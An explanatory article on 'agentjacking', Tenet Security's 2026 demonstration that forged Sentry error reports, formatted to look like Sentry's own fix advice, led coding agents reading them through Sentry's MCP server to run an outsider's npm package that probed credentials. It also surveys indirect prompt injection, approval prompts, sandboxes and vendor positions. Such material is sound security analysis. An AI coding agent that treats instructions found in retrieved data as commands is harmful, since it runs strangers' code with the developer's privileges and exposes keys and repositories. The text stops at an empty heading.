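# Agentjacking: how fake error reports hijacked AI coding agents

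## Error trackers, coding agents and planted instructions

In June 2026 the security company Tenet Security showed that an outsider could get AI coding agents to run the outsider's code on a developer's machine by sending a fake crash report to Sentry, a service that software teams use to track errors. Tenet named the attack agentjacking. It matters because the outsider does not have to break into anything, since the fake report enters through a channel that Sentry leaves open on purpose. According to Tenet's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), the agent runs the code with the developer's own privileges, so the code can reach passwords and access keys.

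### Error reports and the public key

Software mostly fails where its developers can't see it, so they use error trackers to find out. Without one, if a shop's checkout page crashes in a customer's browser, the customer closes the tab and the developer never hears about it. To use a tracker, the developer adds a small library from the tracking service to the application. When an error occurs, the library sends the service an "event" containing the error message, the place in the code where the failure occurred and details such as the browser version. The service groups similar events into "issues" for the team to work through. Sentry is among the best-known of these services. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, a report on later research by Tenet, put the number of developers using Sentry at four million.

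Sentry gives each project a Data Source Name, or DSN, so that every event reaches the right team. The DSN combines an address and a key in one string, and the library needs it to send events. A program on a company's own server can keep the key in a setting that outsiders never see. But a web page's code runs in the visitor's browser, which has to download it first, so visitors can read any key or password it contains. Sentry can't ask visitors to log in either, because they have no Sentry account. A service that collects crash reports from visitors' browsers therefore has to accept reports from strangers.

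Sentry's answer was to limit what the key can do. Its documentation page *Data Source Name (DSN)* calls these keys "safe to keep public" because they only allow the submission of new events and give no read access. (DSNs once also had a secret part, which Sentry now describes as effectively deprecated.) Sentry acknowledges that anyone with the key can abuse it by sending a project events with any content they like. It calls this "a rare occurrence" and says customers can block the sender's network address or replace the key. A Sentry help page for customers who have noticed their key in their website's code says that a visible key is not a vulnerability, since whoever holds it cannot read, modify or delete data.

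This reasoning covers what a stranger could take out of a project or damage inside it, but not what a false report could do to its reader. That omission was reasonable while the reader was a developer. A flood of fake errors could waste an afternoon, but a developer might be suspicious of a single error report that recommended running an unfamiliar program. People do fall for planted text, but there was still a person between the report and the command line. Sentry's judgement that a public key is harmless depended on that person more than is clear from its documentation. Then coding agents began reading the reports.

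### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program around it, often called a harness, carries out some of what the model writes. Claude Code, Cursor and Codex are agents built for programming.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the cycle works in OpenAI's Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either an answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness makes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of requesting another call. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

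Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix some failing tests. The model might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The user specifies none of these steps; each follows from what the previous one turned up. An agent is useful because what it reads changes what it does next, which is also what an attacker needs. The reach of the tools matters too, since Claude Code can use the developer's terminal and, according to Anthropic, run any command there that the developer could.

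By default, a coding agent works with the files and programs on one computer. Crash reports are in Sentry and design documents are elsewhere. Until late 2024, each connection between an AI system and an outside service needed its own custom code. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) announced an open standard to replace this custom code. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a service provides a program called an MCP server, and any agent that supports the standard can connect to it.

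MCP fits into the loop without changing it. The agent's software gets a list of tool names and descriptions from the server. The model picks a tool, the software passes the call to the server, and the server's result goes back to the model as more text. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own judgement of what the task requires. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. The protocol leaves the design of the user's controls to whoever builds the agent.

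In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture, a server cannot see the whole conversation or look into other servers, and the application that runs the agent enforces this separation. But these security boundaries do not separate the servers' results from the user's request once both are in the prompt. Both have to be there because the model can only work with what its prompt contains.

Sentry runs an MCP server. A developer connects an agent to it by logging in to Sentry and granting permission, after which the agent can look up issues and errors directly. Sentry's suggested requests include asking the agent to diagnose a given issue and propose solutions. The login establishes that the developer has a right to read the project's reports and that the reports come from Sentry, but not who wrote them. An agent with a properly authenticated connection to a reputable service may therefore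 receive text from anyone who has the project's public key.

### Data, instructions and prompt injection

A developer reading an error report can tell its contents apart from their boss's instructions. A language model receives both as a single sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, and predicts the next token from those so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, because under the hood there is "only ever 'next token'".

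Engineers have faced this problem before. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right note could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how the industry fixed this in the 1980s with a signalling system that moved the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database cannot interpret the text as a command.

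Language models have no equally firm way to separate instructions from data. Bolin explains that Codex gives each message in its initial prompt a role, which indicates how much weight the content should have, with the system's and developer's messages above the user's. Model makers also train their models to prioritise genuine instructions over anything in the data that resembles one. David C regards all such measures as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. A label can make a model less likely to act on a planted instruction, whereas a parameterised query makes the equivalent mistake impossible. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

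The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types text into a chatbot to override its developer's instructions, perhaps to get around a content rule or to make the chatbot reveal those instructions. Most of the harm stays within the attacker's own session.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will later process for someone else, and the model follows them as if that person had given them. David C's example is a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the recruiter may never see that sentence.

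Greshake, Endres and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). They wrote that researchers had until then assumed the attacker was the person prompting the model. That assumption no longer held because companies had just begun to connect models to search engines, email and other software. The team tried its attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications it built on GPT-4. Bing Chat's sidebar in Microsoft's browser could read the page on display, and the researchers found that text on the page could steer the model even when the user couldn't see it.

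The paper by Greshake and colleagues sorts injections by how they reach the model. In a passive injection, the attacker leaves text in a public place and waits for the model to retrieve it. In an active one, the attacker sends the text, for example by email to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. A fake error report combines the two, because the attacker sends it to a chosen company but it then sits in a list until a developer asks an agent to look at it. The paper also compares processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, one of the outcomes security engineers fear most. For a chatbot in a browser sidebar, this was largely an analogy, because the injected text was English that only the model processed. If the model has access to a terminal, the same kind of text can lead it to run actual code on the developer's machine.

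Security engineers have long called a program in this position a "confused deputy". Someone who lacks the program's privileges tricks it into using them on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and recommends that designers assume some confusion will happen and limit the damage it can do.

### Approval prompts, sandboxes and egress control

Makers of coding agents do build in such limits. The most familiar is the approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. But NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the chipmaker's team of in-house attackers, warns that developers who face a stream of these prompts may get used to approving them without reading them.

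Autonomous modes ask the user for approval less often. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a second model) reviews most of the agent's proposed actions and blocks those that look risky. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the program goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Recent versions start in this mode when a developer opens an ordinary terminal session, unless the developer or the company has set something else. Anthropic's *Permission modes* also describes a bypass mode, which drops nearly all the approval prompts. Sentry's reasoning about public keys relied on a person who may now neither read the report nor approve the command.

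A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, credentials and network addresses a program can reach, whatever the program tries to do. Sandboxes vary in what they cover. The one in Codex applies to the tool that runs shell commands, while tools from MCP servers fall outside it and, as Bolin notes, have to enforce their own limits. A command that the model issues after reading a Sentry report would still go through the shell tool, so the sandbox would apply if the developer has left it on.

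Egress control limits which outside addresses a program may contact. NVIDIA lists it first among the controls it considers mandatory, because code that cannot reach arbitrary sites has trouble sending stolen data to them.

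## How a fake error report led an agent to run a stranger's code

### The disclosure

Tenet reported its findings to Sentry on June 3, 2026. By Tenet's account, which Callahan (2026) relays in *Agentjacking*, Sentry's leadership acknowledged the findings the same day but declined to fix the root cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible". Tenet published its report, by Ron Bobrov, Barak Sternberg and Nevo Poran, six days later, on June 9. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it in public. They usually wait because a repair is coming, but Tenet says Sentry had already ruled one out.

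Infosecurity Magazine covered the story on June 11 in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. By June 12, The Hacker News (2026) had reported that Sentry had turned on a service-wide filter to block one specific string of text. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, that string came from Tenet's own test.

Some accounts give a later date for the disclosure. Callahan gives June 17, which can't be right if two outlets had covered the research by June 12. *Agentjacking* (Vaughan, 2026), a post from June 16, also gives June 9 as the publication date. The most likely explanation is that Tenet launched publicly as a company on June 17, and SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the launch and the research together. Hackread says Tenet's testing period ended on June 17, which is odd because the report was published eight days earlier. Tenet may have continued testing after publication,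 but if so, the extra days did not change the headline figures, because The Hacker News had already reported the same ones.

The launch is also a reason to judge Tenet's broader claims separately from the mechanism it demonstrated. Tenet sells software that monitors agents while they run, and its report concludes that the agent's runtime is the only place left to catch the attack. A Tenet Security brochure in circulation by March 2026 already used "Agentjacking" for instructions hidden in emails or customer records. None of this casts doubt on the demonstration, which rests on features that Sentry documents openly.

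Dark Reading published *Fake Bug Report Hijacks AI Coding Agents at Scale*, apparently in July, and TechSpective (2026) released a podcast episode about Sternberg's work on August 20. By then Tenet had extended the attack to other services under the name Ghostjacking, as Infosecurity Magazine reported from the DEF CON security conference.

### From the public key to the command line

The attack begins when an outsider uses a project's public key to send Sentry a report of a crash that never happened. Sentry accepts almost anything as a report because nobody can predict what a crash will look like. An error message might include text a customer typed, a web address or a fragment of code, so a tracker that rejected strange-looking reports would lose some of the ones developers most need. The sender therefore controls most of what an event contains, including the error message, the supposed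 location of the fault and the supposed user's details. According to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*, Sentry files the forged event as a legitimate application error. The design assumes that reports come from the application. Sentry knew that strangers could send fake reports, but expected them to be clutter.

To get the agent to run a command, Tenet made its fake error report look like advice from Sentry. Sentry's MCP server returns events in a structured layout, and Tenet formatted the text of its fake event to match. When the server placed that text in the layout, part of it looked like a section in which Sentry recommended a fix. According to Tenet Security, the text that reached the agent was "visually and structurally indistinguishable" from Sentry's real guidance. A heading in the layout is a reliable sign that Sentry wrote the section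 only if nobody else can produce one.

At this point the fake report is harmless. If the team has no agent connected to Sentry, the report may sit in the list of issues until someone deletes it. The attack needs a developer to ask an agent for help. In Tenet's scenario, the developer asks it to fix the project's unresolved issues. That is a sensible use of the tool, but the developer may not have read the list and assumes that everything in it is a fault in their own software.

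The agent then queries Sentry through the MCP server, which correctly returns the issues that an authorised customer asks for, with the false event among the real ones. The mistake is to treat text that Sentry stored as text that Sentry wrote. Tenet describes the server as returning the data "as trusted system output", a phrase that several news reports repeat and that could give the impression that the server has verified the contents. The outsider adds one record to the data that the tool retrieves but doesn't alter the tool itself, so TechSpective goes slightly too far in saying that the attack leaves the agent alone and touches the tool that the agent trusts.

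Sentry's MCP server only returned text and could not run the suggested command. In Tenet's test, the agent read the command and ran it using a separate tool, its access to the command line. The command downloaded a package of Tenet's from npm, the public registry where JavaScript developers share code, and ran it.

Running an npm package is an ordinary debugging step, and an agent that refused to do it would be of limited use. The mistake was assuming that a step the agent found in something it read would serve the developer's task. The operating system didn't block the package because it ran with the developer's privileges.

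The danger comes from letting the same agent read Sentry's reports and run commands. If the agent could only read the reports, it might have repeated the bad advice to the developer, who could have questioned it. An agent with a command line but no connection to Sentry would never have seen the fake report. A security team that reviewed the two tools separately could reasonably approve both, since one only reads error reports and the other only runs commands, as developers do all day.

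Tenet got the attack to work with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Hackread lists Windows, macOS and automated cloud pipelines among the environments where it succeeded. In these pipelines, software can start an agent when some event occurs, with nobody watching to notice an unfamiliar command.

### One debugging session from three sides

Suppose a developer at an online shop starts the morning with six open issues in Sentry. Five are real, including a checkout page that fails in an older browser. The sixth is a fake that an outsider sent overnight. It contains [PLANTED INSTRUCTION] where Sentry's advice might appear. This placeholder stands for a command that downloads and runs the outsider's program.

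The developer asks the agent to go through the open issues and fix what it can, then turns to something else. Twenty minutes later, the screen shows that the agent has fetched the issues, read the checkout code, changed a few lines and run the tests. It has also run a diagnostic program for the sixth issue, and the output looks unremarkable. The victim in Tenet's demonstration also saw only benign diagnostics, according to HEAL Security. The checkout page works again, so the developer has good reason to think the session went well.

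If the agent had to ask before running each command, [PLANTED INSTRUCTION] would appear in an approval prompt, and a careful developer might wonder where the package had come from. But the developer might already have seen many prompts that morning, and the agent could describe the command as the recommended fix for an open issue. Tenet writes that the attack needs no interaction beyond the developer's normal workflow. For a developer who uses approval prompts, that is true only if approving the command counts as normal workflow.

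The agent's prompt now holds the developer's request followed by Sentry's reply. For five of the issues, the reply gives an error and its location in the code, and the model has to work out the cause. For the sixth, it also gives a fix. The model tries the fix next, as a new employee probably would if they found one written into a ticket.

Tenet says the agent cannot verify whether an event came from a real crash. The agent might search the shop's code for the place where the sixth error supposedly occurred and find no such place. But this would be weak evidence, because the version of a website that customers use often differs from the copy on a developer's laptop. An outsider could also choose an error vague enough to fit almost any website.

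Sentry has even less evidence of an attack. During the night it receives an event with a valid key, along with all the events that the shop's visitors generate. In the morning a logged-in customer asks for the open issues and gets them. The command then runs on a laptop that Sentry cannot observe, and anything the program steals goes to an address unconnected to Sentry.

The shop's security software is also unlikely to catch the attack. A web application firewall inspects traffic to the shop's website, but the fake report went straight to Sentry's servers. Access controls don't block the agent's actions because the developer's own account is allowed to perform them. Endpoint detection software monitors the programs on the laptop, but a familiar coding tool downloading a package from a registry the developer uses every week is unlikely to look suspicious.

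Tenet calls this pattern the Authorized Intent Chain. "Every action in the chain is authorized," it writes, whereas security products look for unauthorized behaviour. But the developer authorized this command only in the sense of having given the agent permission to run commands in general. They never knowingly agreed to this one and would have refused it if they had understood what it was. The session's permissions cover kinds of action, such as reading issues or running programs, and nothing in the session checks on whose behalf the agent is acting.

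An investigator who arrived later would face a similar problem. The security blog Zerberos points out that the agent acted as the developer, from the developer's machine and during working hours, so the record looks like ordinary work. An attack like Tenet's can still leave traces, though nobody in this session has a reason to look for them. A command that downloads a package will normally leave files behind, and a network log may show the connection to the outsider's server. The blog post's claim that there is no malware on the disk therefore seems too strong, as does Tenet's description of the attack as "invisible to every security control".

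### What the outsider could reach

Tenet wrote its test package to find out what a thief could have taken, without taking it. According to HEAL Security, the package probed the environment variables, checked the sizes of configuration files for cloud and container services, and inspected the machine's network interfaces. It then sent a limited summary to a Tenet server in messages labeled as a security scan.

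Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to the programs a user starts. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in them rather than in the source code, where they can leak along with the code. This doesn't protect the keys here, because a program that the agent starts usually inherits the agent's variables. The outsider's code may therefore have the keys as soon as it starts.

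These variables may hold, for example, keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS, tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub, and tokens for Sentry itself, according to Tenet. An AWS key lets its holder use the company's cloud account within the limits the company has set on that key. A Sentry token can carry permission to read a project's data, which partly undoes the protection of making the public key write-only.

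The package could also reach credentials for Git, the system most developers use to record and share versions of their code, along with the addresses of private repositories and the developer's identity. An outsider with a working credential could use the addresses to find repositories it is likely to open, and the code in them may be the most valuable thing the company owns. If the credential also allows changes, the outsider could add their own code. Hackread also lists SSH keys, which developers use to log in to remote servers, among the secrets a malicious package could expose.

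In at least one test, Tenet's researchers found live AWS access keys and the addresses of private repositories in a hijacked Claude Code environment, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI 程式開發工具 Claude Code 遭「代理劫持」 數千企業資料恐外洩* (蕃新聞, 2026).

Some reports of the research confuse credentials that an attacker could have reached with credentials that were stolen. Vaughan writes that the attack "exposed credentials at more than 100 organisations". Tenet claims that more than 100 agents acted on its fake errors, but the machines that ran its package did not necessarily hold anything valuable. A summary by the cloud security company Aviatrix describes an attacker who stole credentials, with an estimated loss of $5 million and seven days of downtime. The executions Tenet reported were of its own test package, so those figures can only describe a hypothetical incident.

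The damage from a real attack would depend mostly on what the developer keeps on the machine. Someone whose only key opens a test system and expires within an hour has little to lose. Losing a key to the live servers that has no expiry date is far worse, because it keeps working until somebody replaces it. The developer in the online shop, who saw six issues dealt with and a working checkout page, would not know that the key needed replacing.

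## Four views of what went wrong and who should fix it

Everyone involved seems to accept that Tenet's demonstration worked, but they disagree about which part of the system was at fault. The attack needed an error tracker that accepts reports from strangers, a server that passes those reports to an agent, a model that acts on what it reads, a harness that runs the commands, and a developer who had allowed all of this. Tenet blames the model and sells software to watch it. Sentry, which runs the tracker and the server, points to the companies that make models and agents. Those companies leave much of the responsibility with the developer. Sceptics doubt that security engineers learned much from the episode. Each company tends to find the fault in a part that somebody else maintains, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to check what it sells or runs.

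### Tenet: watch the agent as it acts

Tenet Security argues by elimination, starting with the models, which cannot distinguish the data they read from instructions. It calls this "a limitation of the models themselves, not a misconfiguration that can be patched away". David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, which has no product to sell, had reached much the same conclusion six months earlier. The Next Web reported that Tenet also found agents ran its command even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. If that holds generally, a company can't solve the problem by wording its instructions better.

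Tenet uses the Authorized Intent Chain to argue that companies' existing security products can't solve the problem. These products are "built to catch unauthorized behavior, and this attack contains none", Tenet wrote in a passage that Hackread quotes. In the online shop's debugging session, the agent had permission to read the Sentry issue and to download the package. The harm came from the link between the two steps, because a stranger's text had supplied the command. Ordinary security products generally don't record that link.

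That leaves what co-founder Nevo Poran calls "the moment an agent decides to act", a slogan with a decent argument behind it. Sentry receives the planted text but not the command that follows it. Security software on the laptop can detect the command but not where the agent got it. A program that monitors the agent has access to both, so it could in principle detect that a command the developer never asked for came from a report that anyone could have written.

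The argument also applies beyond Sentry. In August, Tenet demonstrated related attacks through the security company Cloudflare and the monitoring service Datadog. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Tenet described the weaknesses in the three services as "the same shape", because in each case an AI reads outside data that it trusts and can act on. A monitor on the agent could cover all such services, which would take a very long time to repair one by one.

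Tenet sells that monitor, and launched with $6 million in seed funding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026). Its product simulates an agent's likely next moves, intervenes if one looks risky and provides a trace explaining why. Poran and his co-founder, Barak Sternberg, previously worked on Cisco's AI Defense product. Tenet says its software blocked more than ten attempted attacks at one customer in the legal sector. SiliconANGLE describes only one of them, a cross-site scripting attempt, which is an older technique for slipping code into a web page. It is therefore hard to tell from the figure how well the product would handle a fake error report. If the simulation relies on a language model that reads the same text as the agent, planted instructions might mislead it too.

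Tenet's case for monitoring also depends on ruling out every other defense, and its own advice has weakened one of those eliminations. Its August recommendations, listed by Infosecurity Magazine, include denying outbound network access by default and having a person approve any command the agent wants to run. Tenet says the network rule alone stops both the attacker's download and the data leak. It also offers a free tool called Agent-JackStop, which is meant to harden Cursor and Claude Code against planted instructions. Monitoring may well be useful, but Tenet has not shown that it is the only option left, because a company can adopt all of these measures without buying a monitor.

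Tenet is also inconsistent about where the flaw is. Its report first describes "a critical architectural flaw" where Sentry's intake of error reports connects to its MCP server, and later says the flaw is in the models. Both could be true, but they would require different fixes. Infosecurity Magazine reported in June that the attacks exploit an architectural flaw in Sentry.

### Sentry: an open intake has to accept false reports

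Sentry does not appear to have published its own statement on agentjacking. Its best-known comment, that the problem is "technically not defensible", comes from Tenet's account of a private exchange. Callahan attributes the phrase to Sentry's leadership, while Vaughan attributes it to the engineering team. Vaughan also limits the claim to the "ingestion layer", the point where Sentry takes in reports.

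Sentry's case is strong, even reported second-hand. It has to accept error reports from strangers, and a suggested command in a report isn't suspicious by itself, since programming tools often print error messages that tell the developer which command will install a missing component. Stripping out such advice would damage real reports, and if Sentry blocked only known malicious phrases, attackers would use others. Vaughan calls Sentry's answer "architecturally honest".

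Propelex, a company that blogged about the attack, also accepts Sentry's reasoning. It attributes the vulnerability to the way MCP handles trust and sees Sentry as one example among many. That would shift responsibility towards the people who design the protocol and the agents that use it.

Sentry would move it in roughly the same direction. It reportedly spoke of middleware, software that sits between two programs and inspects or changes what passes between them, but reports differ on what it said. According to Hyrax, which sells automated code review, Sentry noted that model vendors already run middleware against this kind of attack. Tenet's results suggest that this protection was not enough. According to CPO Magazine, Sentry advised that middleware is the only way to defend against the attack, which leaves open who would have to build the middleware. Without Sentry's own text, it is hard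 to know which it meant.

Sentry can also point to its public code repository, which presents its MCP server as a tool for coding agents with a human in the loop, according to VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*. A person who checked every command might well have stopped Tenet's, and Sentry doesn't control whether customers turn off the approval prompts. But this defense assumes that a person is reading, which may not be true. The same assumption made the public key look harmless.

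The larger gap in Sentry's argument is that its stated reason applies only to the intake. Sentry also wrote the MCP server, with a layout in which a stranger's text could pass for Sentry's own advice. Even if the intake has to accept anything, the server doesn't have to present it all in the same way. Calling the problem "technically not defensible" doesn't settle whether a different presentation would have stopped the agents.

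Sentry also makes an AI agent called Seer, which reads error reports and suggests fixes. In Tenet's August demonstration, Seer adopted a fake fix as its own conclusion, and a coding agent then trusted Seer. If agent builders are responsible for remedying the problem, Sentry shares that responsibility.

The Next Web summarized the standoff as "Nobody wants to own the fix". That is slightly unfair to the makers of coding agents, who hadn't publicly refused to do anything.

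### The agent makers: the user grants the permissions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor do not appear to have commented publicly on agentjacking. Neither The Hacker News in its report nor Infosecurity Magazine in June carried a reply from any of them. Their position has to be inferred from their general guidance and their handling of other flaws, neither of which was a response to Tenet.

Anthropic has set out its view in the most detail. In its security documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic tells users that the program "only has the permissions you grant it" and that they are responsible for reviewing commands before approving them. Besides manual mode's approval prompts, the documentation lists narrower safeguards. By default, Claude Code does not automatically approve commands that fetch web content. It also asks users to confirm that they trust a new MCP server, but skips this check when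 running non-interactively.

Users can also run shell commands in a sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced features built on sandboxing eight months before Tenet's report, and gave prompt injection as one of the reasons. Still, Anthropic warns that "no system is completely immune to all attacks".

A good argument for leaving the final choice to the user is that Anthropic cannot know what a given laptop holds. A team working on a disposable test machine may reasonably want an agent that never stops to ask, while a team whose laptops hold keys to its live servers should want one that asks for approval. If Anthropic forced the strictest settings on everyone, some developers would approve every prompt without reading it, and others would switch to a less strict product.

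Anthropic takes on more of the work when it runs the machine. In the cloud sessions it hosts, it limits network access by default and keeps the user's real GitHub token outside the sandbox. On a developer's own laptop, the developer or employer has to set the limits. This is at least consistent, since in both cases whoever controls the computer decides what the agent can reach.

Some of the guidance doesn't suit agentjacking, however. Anthropic encourages users to write their own MCP servers or choose servers from providers they trust. Most developers would trust Sentry, and in Tenet's test Sentry's server returned the records it was supposed to. Choosing a provider carefully doesn't help much if its server passes on text from strangers. Anthropic says it does not audit the security of any MCP server, but an audit only for malicious code would have found nothing wrong with Sentry's.

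Claude Code fetches web pages in a separate context window, so a possibly malicious page does not go straight into the main session's prompt. Anthropic's documentation lists no equivalent for results from MCP servers, yet those results can include Sentry reports from someone just as unknown as the writer of a web page.

Anthropic's account of the user's responsibility is also harder to apply when the user isn't reviewing the agent's actions. In auto mode, Anthropic says, a classifier reviews them "instead of you". Many of the protections in the documentation apply specifically to manual mode, but a session may start in auto mode, depending on the user's plan, where they start the session, and their own or their employer's settings. The user can still set rules that force a prompt, and an employer can turn auto mode off. But if the classifier lets a harmful command through, it seems a stretch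 to say the user approved it.

OpenAI gives companies similar advice in a paper on securing agents. The advice is sound, and it leaves most of the work to the customer. The paper's principles include "Assume context is untrusted" and "Constrain authority to the task at hand". A company that followed both would have treated the fake report as untrusted text and would not have given its cloud keys to an agent repairing a checkout page.

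The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, calls agent security a "shared responsibility" of model developers, the organisations that deploy agents and the people who use them. That's hard to disagree with, but it leaves unclear who should act first when each party expects the others to.

The makers do act when a researcher finds a specific flaw in their own software. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged of Novee Security, who builds AI agents for security testing, repeatedly got past the protections in Claude Code's automated GitHub workflow. Anthropic patched each hole and paid him each time. Google responded to a related finding in its Gemini coding agent with an "Update to the Trust Model", a title Meged preferred because it treated the problem as structural.

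Before Tenet's August presentation at DEF CON, Anthropic also fixed a flaw that Tenet had found in the Claude Desktop application, SC Media reported. Tenet says Anthropic did not issue a CVE, the public catalogue number that helps customers track a flaw.

Agentjacking doesn't fit this routine of reports and patches. In Google's case, a restriction set by the operator wasn't enforced. In Tenet's Sentry test, as far as the published accounts show, the harness only ran a command that its settings allowed, so there was no obvious bug to report.

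Meged, by contrast, says that in the cases he studied the vulnerabilities lay in how the harness decided what to trust, and that prompt injection "was just the delivery mechanism". He also worries that vendors who pay for bugs one at a time treat each as closed while the underlying exposure remains. His employer sells security testing, so he has an interest as well. His diagnosis is more hopeful than Tenet's, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor write their own harnesses and can change them, while nobody knows how to make a language model reliably separate data from instructions.

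### The sceptics: a known problem with known remedies

The sceptics are a loose group. Some of the trade press reported Tenet's broader claims cautiously, and the best support for that caution comes from people who wrote before Tenet published. Most of them have no rival product to promote, though NVIDIA has a stake in agents because it sells the chips that many agents run on.

One view is that Tenet found an unusually good example of a familiar attack. Greshake and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in 2023. Before Tenet's disclosure, NVIDIA's red team had listed malicious MCP server responses, pull requests and project configuration files as ways to plant instructions for a coding agent. Infosecurity Magazine was careful to attribute the claim of a "new class of attack" to the researchers.

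The sceptics also object to how people read Tenet's headline number. Tenet counted 2,388 organisations as exposed, meaning that their Sentry keys would accept a stranger's report. For the attack to work, an organisation also needs an agent that is connected to Sentry and allowed to run commands, and a developer who asks it about the errors. Some of the 2,388 probably have no such agent, so even if Tenet's count is accurate, it doesn't measure how many companies a criminal could have robbed. CPO Magazine added that it was unclear whether anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

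Finally, the sceptics argue that existing controls are useful. Approval prompts, sandboxes and egress control can each interrupt the attack or limit what the attacker can steal. NVIDIA recommended several of these measures against indirect prompt injection in general, and its advice did not depend on knowing about Sentry. Tenet's August advice also supports the sceptics' view.

Propelex reports that the agents that did not run Tenet's command were the ones that happened to ask for confirmation before running unfamiliar commands. This claim comes from a company blog and needs better support. Propelex dismisses these cases as "a configuration coincidence, not a prompt-injection defense". A sceptic could answer that an approval prompt exists to stop unfamiliar commands, and that it works regardless of why someone left it on. If the report is right, the prompt stopped the command, but a team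 that has the prompt on by luck could lose it the next time its settings change.

The sceptics therefore hold the company that connects the agent to its tools responsible for most of the fix. This view describes what a careful company could do, but NVIDIA's own warning about developers who approve prompts out of habit suggests that many teams are less careful. Those teams can still be vulnerable even though the problem has been well known for three years.

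### Where the four views part

Much of the quarrel is about who should pay for a repair, and evidence can't settle that alone. But the positions also rest on five disputed points that evidence can at least narrow down:

- **How many organisations are at risk.** Tenet points to the 2,388 with usable keys and to the more than 100 agents that acted on its fake errors. Sceptics want to know how many of the 2,388 have an agent that could do the same.

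- **Whether the attack is new.** This is partly a quarrel about words, but it affects the blame. If the danger had been familiar since 2023, Sentry and the agent makers had time to plan for it.

- **Whether the platform could stop it.** Sentry says that it cannot do so at the intake. Its reported reason does not deal with the MCP server.

- **Whether models can learn to resist it.** Tenet treats the weakness as a limitation that no patch will remove. Sentry's position assumes that the makers can do something about it, either in the model or in the software around it, while Anthropic offers safeguards and no guarantee.

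- **Whether existing controls catch it.** Tenet says that no security control sees the attack, and sceptics reply that several can stop it. These claims are compatible up to a point, because a sandbox could prevent the theft without anyone learning that an attack had taken place.

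## What the published test figures show

Nearly every account of agentjacking repeats four figures from Tenet: 2,388 exposed organisations, more than 100 agents that ran Tenet's code, an 85% success rate, and one affected company worth about $250 billion. Nobody outside Tenet appears to have reproduced them. The figures also measure different things, which several reports have mixed up.

### Exposed keys

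The 2,388 organisations each had a public Sentry key that Tenet classed as usable. HEAL Security says Tenet used passive reconnaissance, which normally means looking at public material without sending anything to the target. The obvious way to check whether a key still works, though, is to send an event with it. Tenet may have done that, or it may have assumed that keys on live websites worked.

The true number is probably much higher than 2,388. A company that uses Sentry in its web pages has to publish a key, so the count mostly reflects how widely Tenet searched. The Hacker News accordingly writes "at least" 2,388.

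Of these organisations, 71 (3%) appear in the top million of Tranco, a ranking of websites by popularity. Most of the others presumably have little web traffic. Callahan writes that the exposure covers more than 30 countries and sectors including finance, healthcare and government, but gives no breakdown.

### Agents that ran the code

The count of more than 100 executions is Tenet's best evidence because it comes from real developers' machines. HEAL Security lists those affected as a large cloud company, a hosting provider, scientific software firms, startups and individual developers.

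Tenet's own summary counts agents, and one company can have many, so the number of organisations may be smaller. But Hackread reports agents at more than 100 organisations, and SiliconANGLE reports that Tenet tested "more than 100 enterprise environments", which doesn't fit a list that includes people working alone. A hundred agents spread across a hundred companies would suggest a common weakness, but if they all belonged to, say, fifteen companies, the result might only show that those companies had careless settings.

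Reports also differ on the $250 billion company. Hackread and Callahan describe it as a Fortune 100 technology company. According to Hyrax (2026), the valuation is that of the affected enterprise's parent, and the enterprise itself could be much smaller. Either way, the figure is the owner's stock market value, and the agent may have been running on one developer's laptop with access to very little.

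### The denominator of the 85%

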